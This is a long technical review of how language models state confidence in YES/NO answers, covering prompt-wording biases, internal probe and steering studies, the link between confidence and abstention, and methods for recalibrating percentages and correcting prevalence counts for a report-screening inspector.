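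Claims that stated confidence is better than token probability, or the reverse, are therefore hard to interpret unless the study gives the exact prompt it used when reading the token probabilities. The problem is probably smaller for YES or NO answers. When Kim and Kang repeated the test with multiple-choice questions answered by a single letter, the AUROC gap between the two measures changed by only 0.043 on average, and the same measure always had the higher AUROC. Circo's test with injury codes and Landesberg's with replies A and B are closer to that format, so there is less reason to distrust their finding that stated confidence was better calibrated.

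### A lean towards YES or NO

The form of a question can also change the verdict itself. People tend to agree with whatever a survey question proposes, and Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. Five models from 2024 and 2025 sorted legal texts with two possible labels, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Some prompts asked the model to choose a label, and others asked about the first label in a YES-or-NO question. These are GPT-4o's results on 3,394 English items:

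| Form of the question | Reply that selects the first label | Share selecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this valid or void? | "Valid" | 63% |
| Is this valid? | YES | 37% |
| Do you agree that this is valid? | YES | 42% |
| Do you disagree that this is valid? | NO | 43% |

All five models chose the first label less often when the question became "Is this valid?". The number of answers against it rose by 31% to 203%. Results in German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

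The models seem inclined to reject whichever label the question proposes. Braun concludes instead that they lean towards the word "no", whatever it means, but the last row of the table doesn't fit this well. In that row, NO selects the first label, so a lean towards NO should have pushed the share above 63%, but it was 43%. The other four models also said NO to this question less often than their choices between the two labels would imply.

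Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found that some newer models lean strongly towards YES and others towards NO. They gave 29 models short logic questions, such as whether a person who will probably be at a party might be there. They scored each model separately on the questions where YES was right and those where NO was right, and kept the lower score, so a model that always says YES gets zero. Only nine models did better than chance.

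When questions contained a negation, accuracy varied by as much as 64 percentage points between wordings with the same meaning, such as "incorrect" and "not correct". Part of the reason may be that "Is it not correct that...?" often invites a YES in ordinary English.

An inspector who asks "Does this report describe a safety incident?" may therefore get fewer YES answers than one who asks the model to choose between INCIDENT and NO INCIDENT. Neither form is always more accurate. In Braun's test, switching to YES and NO increased GPT-4o's correct rejections by 48% and its mistaken rejections by 29%. An inspector who mainly worries about missed incidents should try both forms on labelled reports that include plenty of real incidents.

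### Choosing a prompt

This evidence supports a fairly simple prompt that gives one report, asks a positive question without "not", and has the model write the answer before the percentage. Both can go in the same reply, since asking for the percentage separately requires another model call and has no clear advantage. The prompt should leave out praise, criticism and unusual ranges. If it includes sample replies, their percentages should differ, because Zhang and colleagues found that varied examples helped preserve how well stated confidence ranks answers by their likelihood of being correct.

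The choice between a 0-to-100 scale and a 0-to-20 scale is less clear. Dai and Wang got slightly better results with the shorter scale, but none of their tasks was a YES-or-NO question. A user who uses the shorter scale should tell the model that each step is worth five percentage points, so 17 means 85%.

Using one prompt consistently matters more than finding the best one. If the inspector rewords the prompt halfway through the 1,000 reports, an 80% from the first half may not mean the same as an 80% from the second, and a threshold chosen for one half may not suit the other. The inspector should save the exact wording and the model's name with the results, and run a new test on a fresh sample of labelled reports whenever either changes.

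Percentages from different models aren't on one scale either, even when the prompt is identical. These are the commonest numbers that three of the models in Dai and Wang's test wrote:

| Model | Commonest confidence | Share right when it wrote that number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90% | 79% |

Gemini's answers at 100% confidence were right as often as Llama's at 90%. If Gemini answers NO at 100% and GPT-5.2 answers YES at 95%, the NO is less likely to be right, even though its percentage is higher.

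## What inside the model produces the percentage

Rewording a prompt doesn't change the chance that an answer is right, but it often changes the percentage. This makes it tempting to conclude that the number is only words. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model generates the percentage in the same way as any other text.
2. Text of this kind copies how people talk about confidence.
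3. So the percentage carries no information about whether this particular answer is right.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) make most of this case in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*. They call a stated confidence "more text", and argue that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often people are right when they do. All three work for a company that builds a rival kind of model, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They don't take the third step, because they accept that a model's self-assessment can be informative on familiar kinds of question.

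### Testing the premises

A model samples a percentage such as "85" token by token, just as it samples YES or NO. Both can still depend on the report, because the model calculates each token's probability from all the text before it. By the time it writes the number, that text includes the report and the answer, so the number can depend on how well the answer fits the report.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tested the second premise on models with public training data. For each question, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the confidence request and the stated number. They estimated each document's influence by checking whether training on it would change the model in the same direction as training on the reply. In OLMo2-13B,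 the question-related documents were more influential 0.78 times as often as the generic confidence documents were. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, the ratio was 1.42. The premise therefore describes one model better than the other.

Leaving the model's written number out of the calculation hardly changed the ratios, which became 0.75 and 1.41. The researchers see this as a sign that the method is robust. It could also mean that the method detects the influence of the question and the prompt, but shows little about why the model wrote 85 instead of 60.

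The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the second premise were entirely true. People tend to sound surer about the capital of France than about who owned a bakery in 1911, and they are right more often about the capital. A model that copied this habit well would give higher percentages where it was more likely to be right.

The conclusion is false for many models, since their percentages separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but it is nearly true for some small ones. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) gave trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model. The model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers, and its percentages had an AUROC of only 0.554.

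Yet the model's internal activity contained much more information. Cacioli trained *probes*, simple statistical models that use this activity to predict whether the answer is right. Their AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, depending on which part of the model the activity came from.

### A confidence signal stored after the answer

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the internal state, which later layers can use at that token and the ones after it. The state at one token can't depend on anything written after it.

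Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind made use of this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break, and then a request to rate its confidence. At the line break, the model has processed the answer but not yet the request. If it works out its confidence only when asked, changing the state at the line break shouldn't have much effect on the rating. The researchers changed it in several ways:

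| Intervention | What the researchers did | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added the difference between typical high-confidence and low-confidence states, or subtracted it | Rose or fell accordingly |
| Patching | Erased the answer's content, then restored the original state at the line break only | Partly recovered |
| Noising | Replaced the state with an average over 100 questions | Partly disrupted |
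| Swapping | Inserted the state from a question with a much higher or lower rating | Moved towards the other question's rating |
| Attention blocking | Stopped the line break from drawing on the answer | Changed in about 20% of cases |

Steering, patching, noising and swapping had almost no effect when applied one token after the line break, so their effects are specific to the line break itself. The effects at the line break also appeared in earlier layers than those at the point where the model writes its rating. This suggests that the model forms a confidence signal as it writes its answer, stores it just after the answer, and reads it out when asked for a rating.

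Attention blocking also helped trace the second half of this route. With a short prompt, about 21% of ratings changed when the researchers blocked the final position, where the model writes the rating, from attending to the line break. Only about 10%, no more than in a control, changed when they blocked it from attending directly to the question and answer. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the signal had already spread to the words in between. The researchers therefore describe storage as the main route, but not necessarily the only one. They found similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and, for most of the tests, in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

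The stored signal contains more than the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the state at the line break explained 38%. However, the answer's average token probability predicted correctness slightly better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

### How information gets lost before the number

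These experiments refute the strict form of the sceptical argument, at least for the models tested, because the percentage depends on an internal state that the model formed from its answer. The percentage can still poorly reflect what the model contains, as it did in Gemma 3 4B.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer the same questions up to 50 times and looked for a direction in each model's internal state that tracked how often it was right. In Qwen2.5-7B, the position along this direction correlated with accuracy at 0.80. They found another direction that tracked stated confidence. Moving Mistral 7B's state along this second direction changed its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 23% to 99%.

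The two directions were almost at right angles. Their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain good information about their accuracy but do not use it when they write a percentage.

The right angle is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because stated confidence and accuracy could rise together even if the two probes use different parts of the internal state. For example, if one probe reads a kitchen thermometer and another reads a bedroom thermometer, their directions are at right angles because they use different sensors, but both readings rise on a hot day. The models also rated their chance of answering a question correctly before they had answered it, which usually gives less accurate numbers.

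When the prompt asked for an answer and a confidence together, as the inspector's does, the directions for confidence and accuracy tended to oppose each other, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. This worrying result does not seem to hold for all models. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash gave percentages in the same reply as their answers and ranked those answers very well.

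Some components of a model seem to raise its stated confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took wrong answers from two models with 3 billion parameters and replaced them with the right answers before asking for a confidence. In some cases, the model gave the right answer a lower confidence than its own wrong one. The researchers used these cases to find the components responsible, which were mostly in the middle and later layers. Damping ten of them cut expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia questions from 49 to 11 points in one model and from 57 to 2 in the other. A lower ECE alone doesn't show that the percentages rank answers any better.

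Training can recover some of the lost information. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer each training question ten times, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. The first, preregistered attempt kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all the training examples therefore had high confidence, and AUROC fell to 0.509. A second, exploratory attempt added the other questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. However, the trained model gave almost no confidences other than 5% and 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

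### Three readings of "85%"

If the number comes from an internal signal, it is still unclear what the signal represents. There are at least three possibilities:

| What 85% could be | What this predicts |
|---|---|
| An estimate of being right | The number changes with the evidence for the answer, and not with what happens if the answer is wrong |
| A readiness to stand by the answer | The number predicts whether the model will give or withhold the answer, even among answers equally likely to be right |
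| A summary of the reasoning | The number improves when the model reasons for longer, and another model can work out a similar number from the reasoning alone |

The inspector wants the percentage to be the chance that the answer is correct. If 85% mainly reflects how likely the model is to keep its answer when challenged, the model could give high percentages to wrong answers that it would keep, and asking it to be more honest about the odds might not help.

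### Does confidence predict withholding better than correctness?

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues for the readiness reading. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered multiple-choice questions on obscure facts and on science without writing out their reasoning. In a separate call, each model was shown its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct, using either one of ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or a number from 0 to 100. In a third call, the model chose whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. The rating prompt didn't mention this choice.

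Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each model and set of questions. One measured how well the rating separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well it separated answers the model gave from answers it withheld. The AUROC for withholding was higher, by a median of 0.13 for ratings given as worded classes and 0.20 for ratings given as numbers. For token probabilities, which Kumaran had first calibrated on other questions, the median gap was 0.02 and not reliably different from zero.

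The gap remained when Kumaran edited the prompt about withholding to remove a warning to be careful. It also appeared in four reasoning models, with a median of 0.16 for worded classes. In the models that answered without reasoning, token probabilities were better than stated confidence for picking out right answers. In the reasoning models, stated confidence was better in four of the seven comparisons, so the advice to prefer token probabilities doesn't apply to them.

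#### The threshold account

A rival explanation is that the rating only estimates whether the answer is right, and the model withholds any answer rated too low. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions, rating 50 answers at 90% and 50 at 60%, and withholds everything below 75%. Its confidence predicts withholding perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But 5 of the answers at 90% are wrong and 30 of those at 60% are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.70. The gap of 0.30 is larger than the medians Kumaran measured, even though the confidence is only an accurate estimate of being right.

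Kumaran tries to solve this problem with a *residual analysis*, which treats the calibrated token probability as a measure of the model's evidence that an answer is right. A straight-line fit predicts the rating from the token probability, and the residual is the actual rating minus the predicted one. Kumaran reasons that if the rating is just this evidence plus noise, the residual is only noise and should predict neither correctness nor withholding.

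For the worded classes, the residual predicted withholding in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for predicting correctness was 0.49, about the same as guessing. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence has a separate component concerning whether to stand by the answer.

The analysis makes it unlikely that the residual is evidence about correctness that the token probabilities missed. But it doesn't rule out the threshold account, because noise in the rating can also affect the decision. Suppose 100 answers all have a token probability of 75%, and 75 of them are right. The model rates half of them 90% and half 60%, regardless of which are right, and withholds the ones it rates 60%. It is only applying a threshold to a bad estimate of being right, yet the residuals of +15 and −15 points predict withholding perfectly and don't predict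 correctness at all, which is Kumaran's pattern in an extreme form.

Kumaran's prediction holds only if the noise enters as the model writes the rating and doesn't influence the decision to withhold. The experiment doesn't establish this. The result matters to users whichever explanation is right, because in these models the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities couldn't account for generally didn't help find errors.

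#### Evidence from inside the models

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's internal state just after it answered, before any mention of withholding. The probes predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but they predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. The states fell into two fairly distinct groups. The smaller group made up 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withheld.

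This fits the readiness reading well, because an estimate of being right would more naturally vary by degrees. But the threshold account could also explain the difference between the two AUROCs here, and the two groups might differ only in how familiar the questions are to the model.

Steering experiments show that internal confidence affects what models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, an earlier study by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. Without steering, the model chose that option on 28% of questions. Steering towards low confidence raised the share to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7%.

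The researchers built this steering direction from token probabilities, by contrasting questions where an answer was much more probable than withholding with questions where it was only slightly more probable. Its effect on how often the model withheld is therefore not very surprising. Kumaran's later experiment on Gemma 4 is more relevant to the percentage because it used a direction based on stated confidence, with the part shared with token probabilities removed. Steering towards low confidence still made the model withhold more answers. This is good evidence that stated confidence and withholding share an internal cause, though only in one model.

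In the earlier study, stated confidence also helped predict whether each of the four models tested would withhold an answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities and question difficulty. However, stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Other results suggest that stated confidence is less closely linked to decisions to decline a question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found only weak agreement between the two in ten versions of open models, partly because the models' stated confidence was nearly always close to the maximum. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's scores for the answer tokens also predict whether it withholds an answer in simple perceptual tasks, with an AUROC of 0.84.

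In the earlier study, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. When its calibrated token probability was 80%, the model withheld about half of its answers at a threshold of 46%. An inspector who wants to check every report below 80% should therefore ask the model for the percentage and apply the threshold in software.

### Can another model find the confidence in the reasoning?

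In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) argue for the summary reading. They asked a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 270 questions on facts and mathematics and controlled how long it reasoned before answering. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.85 with about 3,400 tokens of reasoning.

Some of the improvement came from factual questions, where 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53% but raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. Podolak and Verma suggest that the model uses the reasoning to try out different answers. If it considers London and Oxford before settling on Cambridge, its uncertainty is visible in the text, and the percentage can reflect it.

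They then gave the reasoning, without the final answer or the percentage, to GPT-4o mini, which listed the answers considered in the reasoning and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to choose each one. They treated an answer as more uncertain when these probabilities were spread more evenly. This measure had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 of DeepSeek's own percentages. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence it can consult directly, and that doubts have to appear in the text before the percentage can reflect them.

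The match is impressive, but it doesn't justify the whole conclusion. The prompt told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence in its reasoning, and in a published example it wrote that it was "pretty confident", so the second model may simply have read such remarks. An internal signal could also have produced the doubts in the reasoning. The two models' measures were about equally good overall, but their correlation was only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful.

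The experiments on Gemma 3 27B also contradict the claim that models have no internal confidence to draw on. Gemma rated its answers without writing out any reasoning, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.71, and changing Gemma's internal state changed them. Podolak and Verma tested only a DeepSeek model, whose inner workings may differ from Gemma's.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a useful general test of whether a model has special access to its own internal state. If it does, it should judge that state better than another model that sees only the same text. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) applied similar logic to correctness by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were right. In one comparison, Qwen predicted the correctness of both models' answers better than Llama did. In another, the two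 did about equally well on Qwen's answers and about equally well on Llama's. Neither result suggests that a model has a special advantage in judging its own answers.

So a model's percentage may contain little that another capable model couldn't work out from the question and the answer. The percentage is still just as useful to the inspector, who only needs to find the errors. Asking a stronger model to rate a cheaper model's answers is therefore a reasonable alternative.

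### Which reading fits best

No single reading explains all the results. The estimate reading explains why percentages rank answers better than chance in most models, and why they usually move in the right direction when a prompt adds evidence. It explains less well why percentages change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as a conversation went on, even when its accuracy stayed the same or rose. A measure based on the token probabilities of its answers often rose over the same turns.

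Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models gave the same answer 18 points more confidence when the conversation presented it as their own. This gives some support to the readiness reading, since a model prepared to stand by its answers would do this. But a model estimating correctness might do it too, if it treats its earlier choice as evidence that the answer is right.

The readings are compatible. A model that withholds answers likely to be wrong needs some estimate of whether it is right, and a reasoning model may get much of that estimate from what it has just written. The evidence for the summary reading is strongest for reasoning models, while the evidence for a stored signal comes mostly from models that answered immediately.

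An experiment could separate the first two readings by varying the stakes. Before asking for the percentage, the experimenter would tell the model either that a wrong answer is harmless or that it could get someone hurt. The answer is equally likely to be right in both cases, so the percentage shouldn't change if it estimates that likelihood, but it should fall with the higher stakes if it reflects readiness to stand by the answer. Kumaran varied the warning only later, when the model decided whether to withhold its answer. The inspector can run this test on 100 reports, keeping the model's answers fixed. Until the result is known, it is safer to leave the stakes out of the prompt and consider them when choosing which reports to check.

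## How to convert a stated percentage into a usable probability

The inspector can use a percentage without knowing what it represents inside the model. If 75% of the reports marked "YES, 95%" turn out to describe incidents, the inspector can treat that answer as a 75% probability of an incident. Researchers call this *recalibration*, which means replacing each stated percentage with the accuracy measured at that percentage on items whose true answers are known.

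### Recalibrating from a labelled sample

The inspector draws a random sample from the pile of reports, and a trained person labels it without seeing the model's answers. The inspector then groups the reports by the model's exact reply and works out the accuracy in each group. Suppose 600 labelled reports give these results:

| Reply | Reports | Right | Accuracy | P(YES) to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
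| YES, 95% | 200 | 150 | 75% ± 6 | 75% |
| YES, 80% | 60 | 33 | 55% ± 13 | 55% |
| NO, 80% | 50 | 40 | 80% ± 11 | 20% |
| NO, 95% | 290 | 284 | 98% ± 2 | 2% |

From then on, the inspector reads every "YES, 95%" as a 75% chance of an incident. The margin of 6 points is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), and the range it gives around the measured accuracy contains the true accuracy in about 95% of samples. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so a margin of 3 points would need 800 reports in that group alone, while a margin of 10 points would need about 72.

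YES and NO answers need separate groups. If the inspector had pooled all 490 replies that stated 95% confidence, their accuracy would have been 89%, which is 14 points too high for the YES answers and 9 points too low for the NO answers.

Observed accuracy is unreliable in very small groups. If the model got all five answers in a group right, the observed accuracy is 100%, but the next such answer could still be wrong. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which gives 6 out of 7, or 86%.

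### Fitting a curve instead

A model that uses many different percentages leaves only a few labels for each. The inspector can then fit one smooth curve to all the labelled YES answers and another to the NO answers. The usual curve works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of c / (1 − c), where c is the stated confidence. It multiplies the log-odds by a number a, adds a number b, and converts the result back to a probability:

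log-odds of being right = a × ln(c / (1 − c)) + b

Standard software for logistic regression finds the a and b that best fit the labels. For the YES answers in the table, a = 0.6 and b = −0.67 fit well. A stated 95% has log-odds of 2.94. The formula changes this to 0.6 × 2.94 − 0.67, or about 1.10, which is a probability of 75%. The same formula converts a stated 80% to 54%. It also works for percentages that the sample didn't contain, such as a stated 90%, which it converts to 66%.

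A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the user has to cap it first, and the choice of cap matters. Afrin and Shihab capped at 99.9999%, which has log-odds of 13.8, three times the 4.6 of a stated 99%. With a cap that high, a few replies at 100% can pull the whole curve towards them. A cap of 99.5% would keep those replies close to the other high percentages.

Most papers call this method Platt scaling. A simpler version, temperature scaling, fixes b at zero and fits only a. Because the log-odds of 50% are zero, no temperature can move a percentage from above 50% to below it. This limitation mattered when Zhao and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence of a small Llama model that got most trivia questions wrong. Temperature scaling lowered the model's ECE from 57 points to 30, while Platt scaling lowered it to 1. A model answering YES or NO rarely gets most questions wrong, but when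 incidents are rare, most of its YES answers can be wrong.

A single curve with a positive value of a keeps the percentages in the same order, as did the adjustment that Hu tested, so it can't help the inspector choose which reports to check first. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a positive value of a in all 22 combinations of model and task. Separate curves for YES and NO can help, because they may show that a "YES, 95%" is more doubtful than a "NO, 80%", as in the table.

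### How many labels each method needs

Grouping makes no assumption about how accuracy changes with confidence, so it works best when the model uses only a few percentages and each has at least 50 to 100 labels. The curve works better when labels are scarce. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) explains that methods with more adjustable parts, such as grouping, tend to fit random noise in a small sample. In one of the tests by Zhao and colleagues, grouping raised the ECE from 18 points to 23, while the curve cut it to 3.

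*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured how many labels each method needed for each type of decision to bring the calibration error below 65% of its original level:

| Method | Labels per type of decision |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 |
| Logistic curve (Platt scaling) | 20 |
| Grouping | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 |

With 40 or more labels per type, the logistic curve did better than temperature scaling, and with 320 its error was 4.6 points, compared with 7.8 for temperature scaling. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 labels helped substantially on mathematics questions, though two of its question sets needed more. In that test, which used token probabilities, the largest improvement often came from isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps that can rise but never fall. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic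 Calibration* (2026) found the logistic curve consistently best, so the choice of method depends partly on the data.

About 50 labelled YES answers and 50 labelled NO answers are therefore a reasonable start for a curve. With a few hundred labelled answers, the inspector can compare the curve with grouping, but the comparison needs labels that neither method has used. Circo also makes this point about unused labels, after isotonic regression on the injury notes changed a token probability of 0.85 to 0.614. That figure equals 35/57, so this step of the regression was probably fitted to 57 notes, which would give it a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

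### Choosing a threshold from costs

Once P(YES) is accurate, the inspector can decide when to act on it. Suppose acting on a report that describes no incident costs C_FP, and ignoring a report that does describe one costs C_FN. If the chance of an incident is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and ignoring the report has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

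If missing an incident is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%. The inspector should then act on the reports marked "NO, 80%" in the table, because one in five of them describes an incident.

Under this rule, the inspector should sometimes ignore a YES. In the earlier case with 20 incidents among 1,000 reports, the model wrote 97% next to every answer, but only 38% of its 47 YES answers were right. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the inspector should ignore all 47. Acting on them would cause 29 false alarms and still miss two incidents, for 31 errors, while ignoring them would miss 20. If a miss is as bad as five false alarms, acting is equivalent to 29 + 2 × 5 = 39 false alarms and ignoring is equivalent to 20 × 5 = 100, so the inspector should act. An inspector who used the uncorrected 97% would act in both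 cases.

The calculation can also include the time a person spends checking an answer. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a miss as a loss of 5, and a careful check, which always finds the truth, as a loss of 0.5. Checking has the lowest expected loss when p is between 10% and 50%. Below 10%, answering NO is better because the expected loss from a miss is less than 0.5, and above 50%, answering YES is better because the expected loss from a false alarm is less than 0.5.

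### Estimating how many items are truly YES

Sometimes the inspector only wants a total, such as the number of incidents in the pile. In the rare-incident case, the pile contains 20 incidents, but counting the YES answers gives 47 and adding up the uncorrected P(YES) values gives 74.

A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects the count. It uses the model's *sensitivity*, the share of true incidents it answers YES to, and its *specificity*, the share of other reports it answers NO to. The share of YES answers has two parts: sensitivity times the true rate, and (1 − specificity) times the rest. Solving for the true rate gives

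true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the observed rate is 4.7%, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 97.04%. The result is 0.0174 / 0.8704, or 2%, which is 20 reports.

The correction can be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model found some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 British police logs. After people reviewed a sample, a related adjustment lowered the estimate to 5.0%, with an interval from 3.7% to 6.5%.

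#### When the correction breaks down

The estimate in the example is exactly 20 only because it uses the true error rates. If the inspector estimated specificity from the labels as 98%, the estimate would be 31 incidents, and at 96% it would be 8. An error of one percentage point is normal with 200 labelled reports that describe no incident. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds more generally that false alarms cause most of the error in the count when YES is rare.

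*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) calls the corrected count meaningless for a condition found in about one record in a thousand, unless specificity is nearly perfect. In its study of police crash reports, the paper therefore applied the correction only within a subset of hits, where the apparent rate was about a thousand times higher.

The formula can also give a negative number, when the share of YES answers is below the model's false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such results with zero, but there may still be true cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic checker that missed most faults and flagged nothing in one batch, and no correction can recover the true rate from a count of zero.

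#### An interval for the corrected count

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, added a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both error rates. Their setting is a model that grades answers as correct or incorrect, but the mathematics is the same. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

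[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

where r is the observed rate among n items, t is the corrected rate, and se and sp are sensitivity and specificity. The labelled sample contains m₀ items that are truly NO and m₁ that are truly YES.

In a simulation with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the uncorrected count almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

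The paper also reports that about 200 labels can give an interval less than 10 points wide, but its example is unusually favourable. The observed rate of 30% is exactly what false alarms alone would produce, so the corrected rate is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. At an observed rate of 50%, the formula gives an interval about 21 points wide for the same 200 labels.

For the inspector, a random sample of 200 labelled reports would include about 196 ordinary reports and four incidents. The corrected estimate would be 20 incidents, give or take 31, with almost three quarters of the variance coming from uncertainty in the specificity. Counting the incidents in that sample, without using the model, would give a smaller margin of about 19.

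Lee and colleagues calculated that if sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and the model can label unlimited items, the correction beats human labels alone only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. If both are below about 85%, it never does. None of the seven models they tested on people's preferences between chatbot replies was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

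Checking all 47 YES answers and a random 200 of the NO answers, as suggested earlier, works better. It shows that 18 of the YES answers are incidents. If the NO sample contains no missed incidents, the total is unlikely to be more than about 31, because if there were 13 or more missed incidents, there would be less than a 1 in 20 chance of the sample containing none of them.

#### When the share of incidents changes

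Unlike accuracy by reply, the corrected count can stay accurate when the share of reports with incidents changes. Suppose another factory has incidents in 10% of its reports, and the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same there. Among 1,000 reports, the model will answer YES about 117 times and be right in 77% of those answers. If the inspector still assumes that 38% of YES answers are right, the estimate will be fewer than 50 incidents, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct total of 100.

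Lee and colleagues recommend the formula for this reason. They show that several alternatives become biased when the true rate differs between the labelled sample and the new items. Their result depends on the model making errors at the same rates in both sets, which may not be true if the second factory writes vaguer reports.

### Whether a correction carries over to another task

Labelling takes the most work, and reusing a correction from an earlier job would avoid it. Afrin and Shihab tested such reuse in September 2026 with thirteen models, including the eight small ones described earlier, and eight tasks of 40 items each. Two of the tasks used yes-or-no questions. They fitted each correction to 24 labelled items from one task and tested it on 24 items from another. They repeated part of the experiment with answers from a different model, which brought the total to 1,176 transfers.

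The main results cover 448 transfers with the eight small models:

| Correction | Labels used | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 24 from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Logistic curve | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Fitting on 16 labels from the target task worked better than fitting on 24 from another task. Temperature scaling did better than the logistic curve here, but that is expected with so few labels. In a fifth of the curves fitted to another task, the slope *a* was almost zero, so nearly every answer got the same percentage.

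Even the best correction lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. For these small models, recalibration mostly removed false confidence, but it couldn't add information that the percentages lacked.

Correcting a model's percentages with a logistic curve fitted to another task can make them less accurate, and the risk appears greater for better models. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such a curve worsened the score in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average Brier score from 0.232 to 0.284, while a curve fitted to 16 labels from the new task improved it to about 0.180. This result comes from only one large model, but it is a good reason not to reuse an old correction just because the model is strong.

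A bad correction can also make decisions worse. Afrin and Shihab accepted only answers with at least 50% confidence. Correcting the confidence with a curve fitted to the other tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty per decision from 0.51 to 0.73.

The difference in accuracy between two tasks was a poor warning of a bad transfer. Its correlation with the harm from the logistic curve was only 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and only 0.09 with answers from the other model. Two tasks can have the same accuracy even if a high percentage means the answer is probably right in one and probably wrong in the other.

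Unlabelled items can't determine the right correction either. Suppose every reply on a new task states 80% confidence, and the true accuracy could be either 25% or 75%. The replies look identical in both cases, so any single correction will be at least 25 percentage points off in one of them.

A new kind of report, such as reports from another factory, therefore needs a new labelled sample, as does a new model, prompt or confidence scale. The old figures also stop being reliable if incidents become more or less common. Sixteen to 50 new labels can correct a large error, but they are too few to prove that the correction is accurate.

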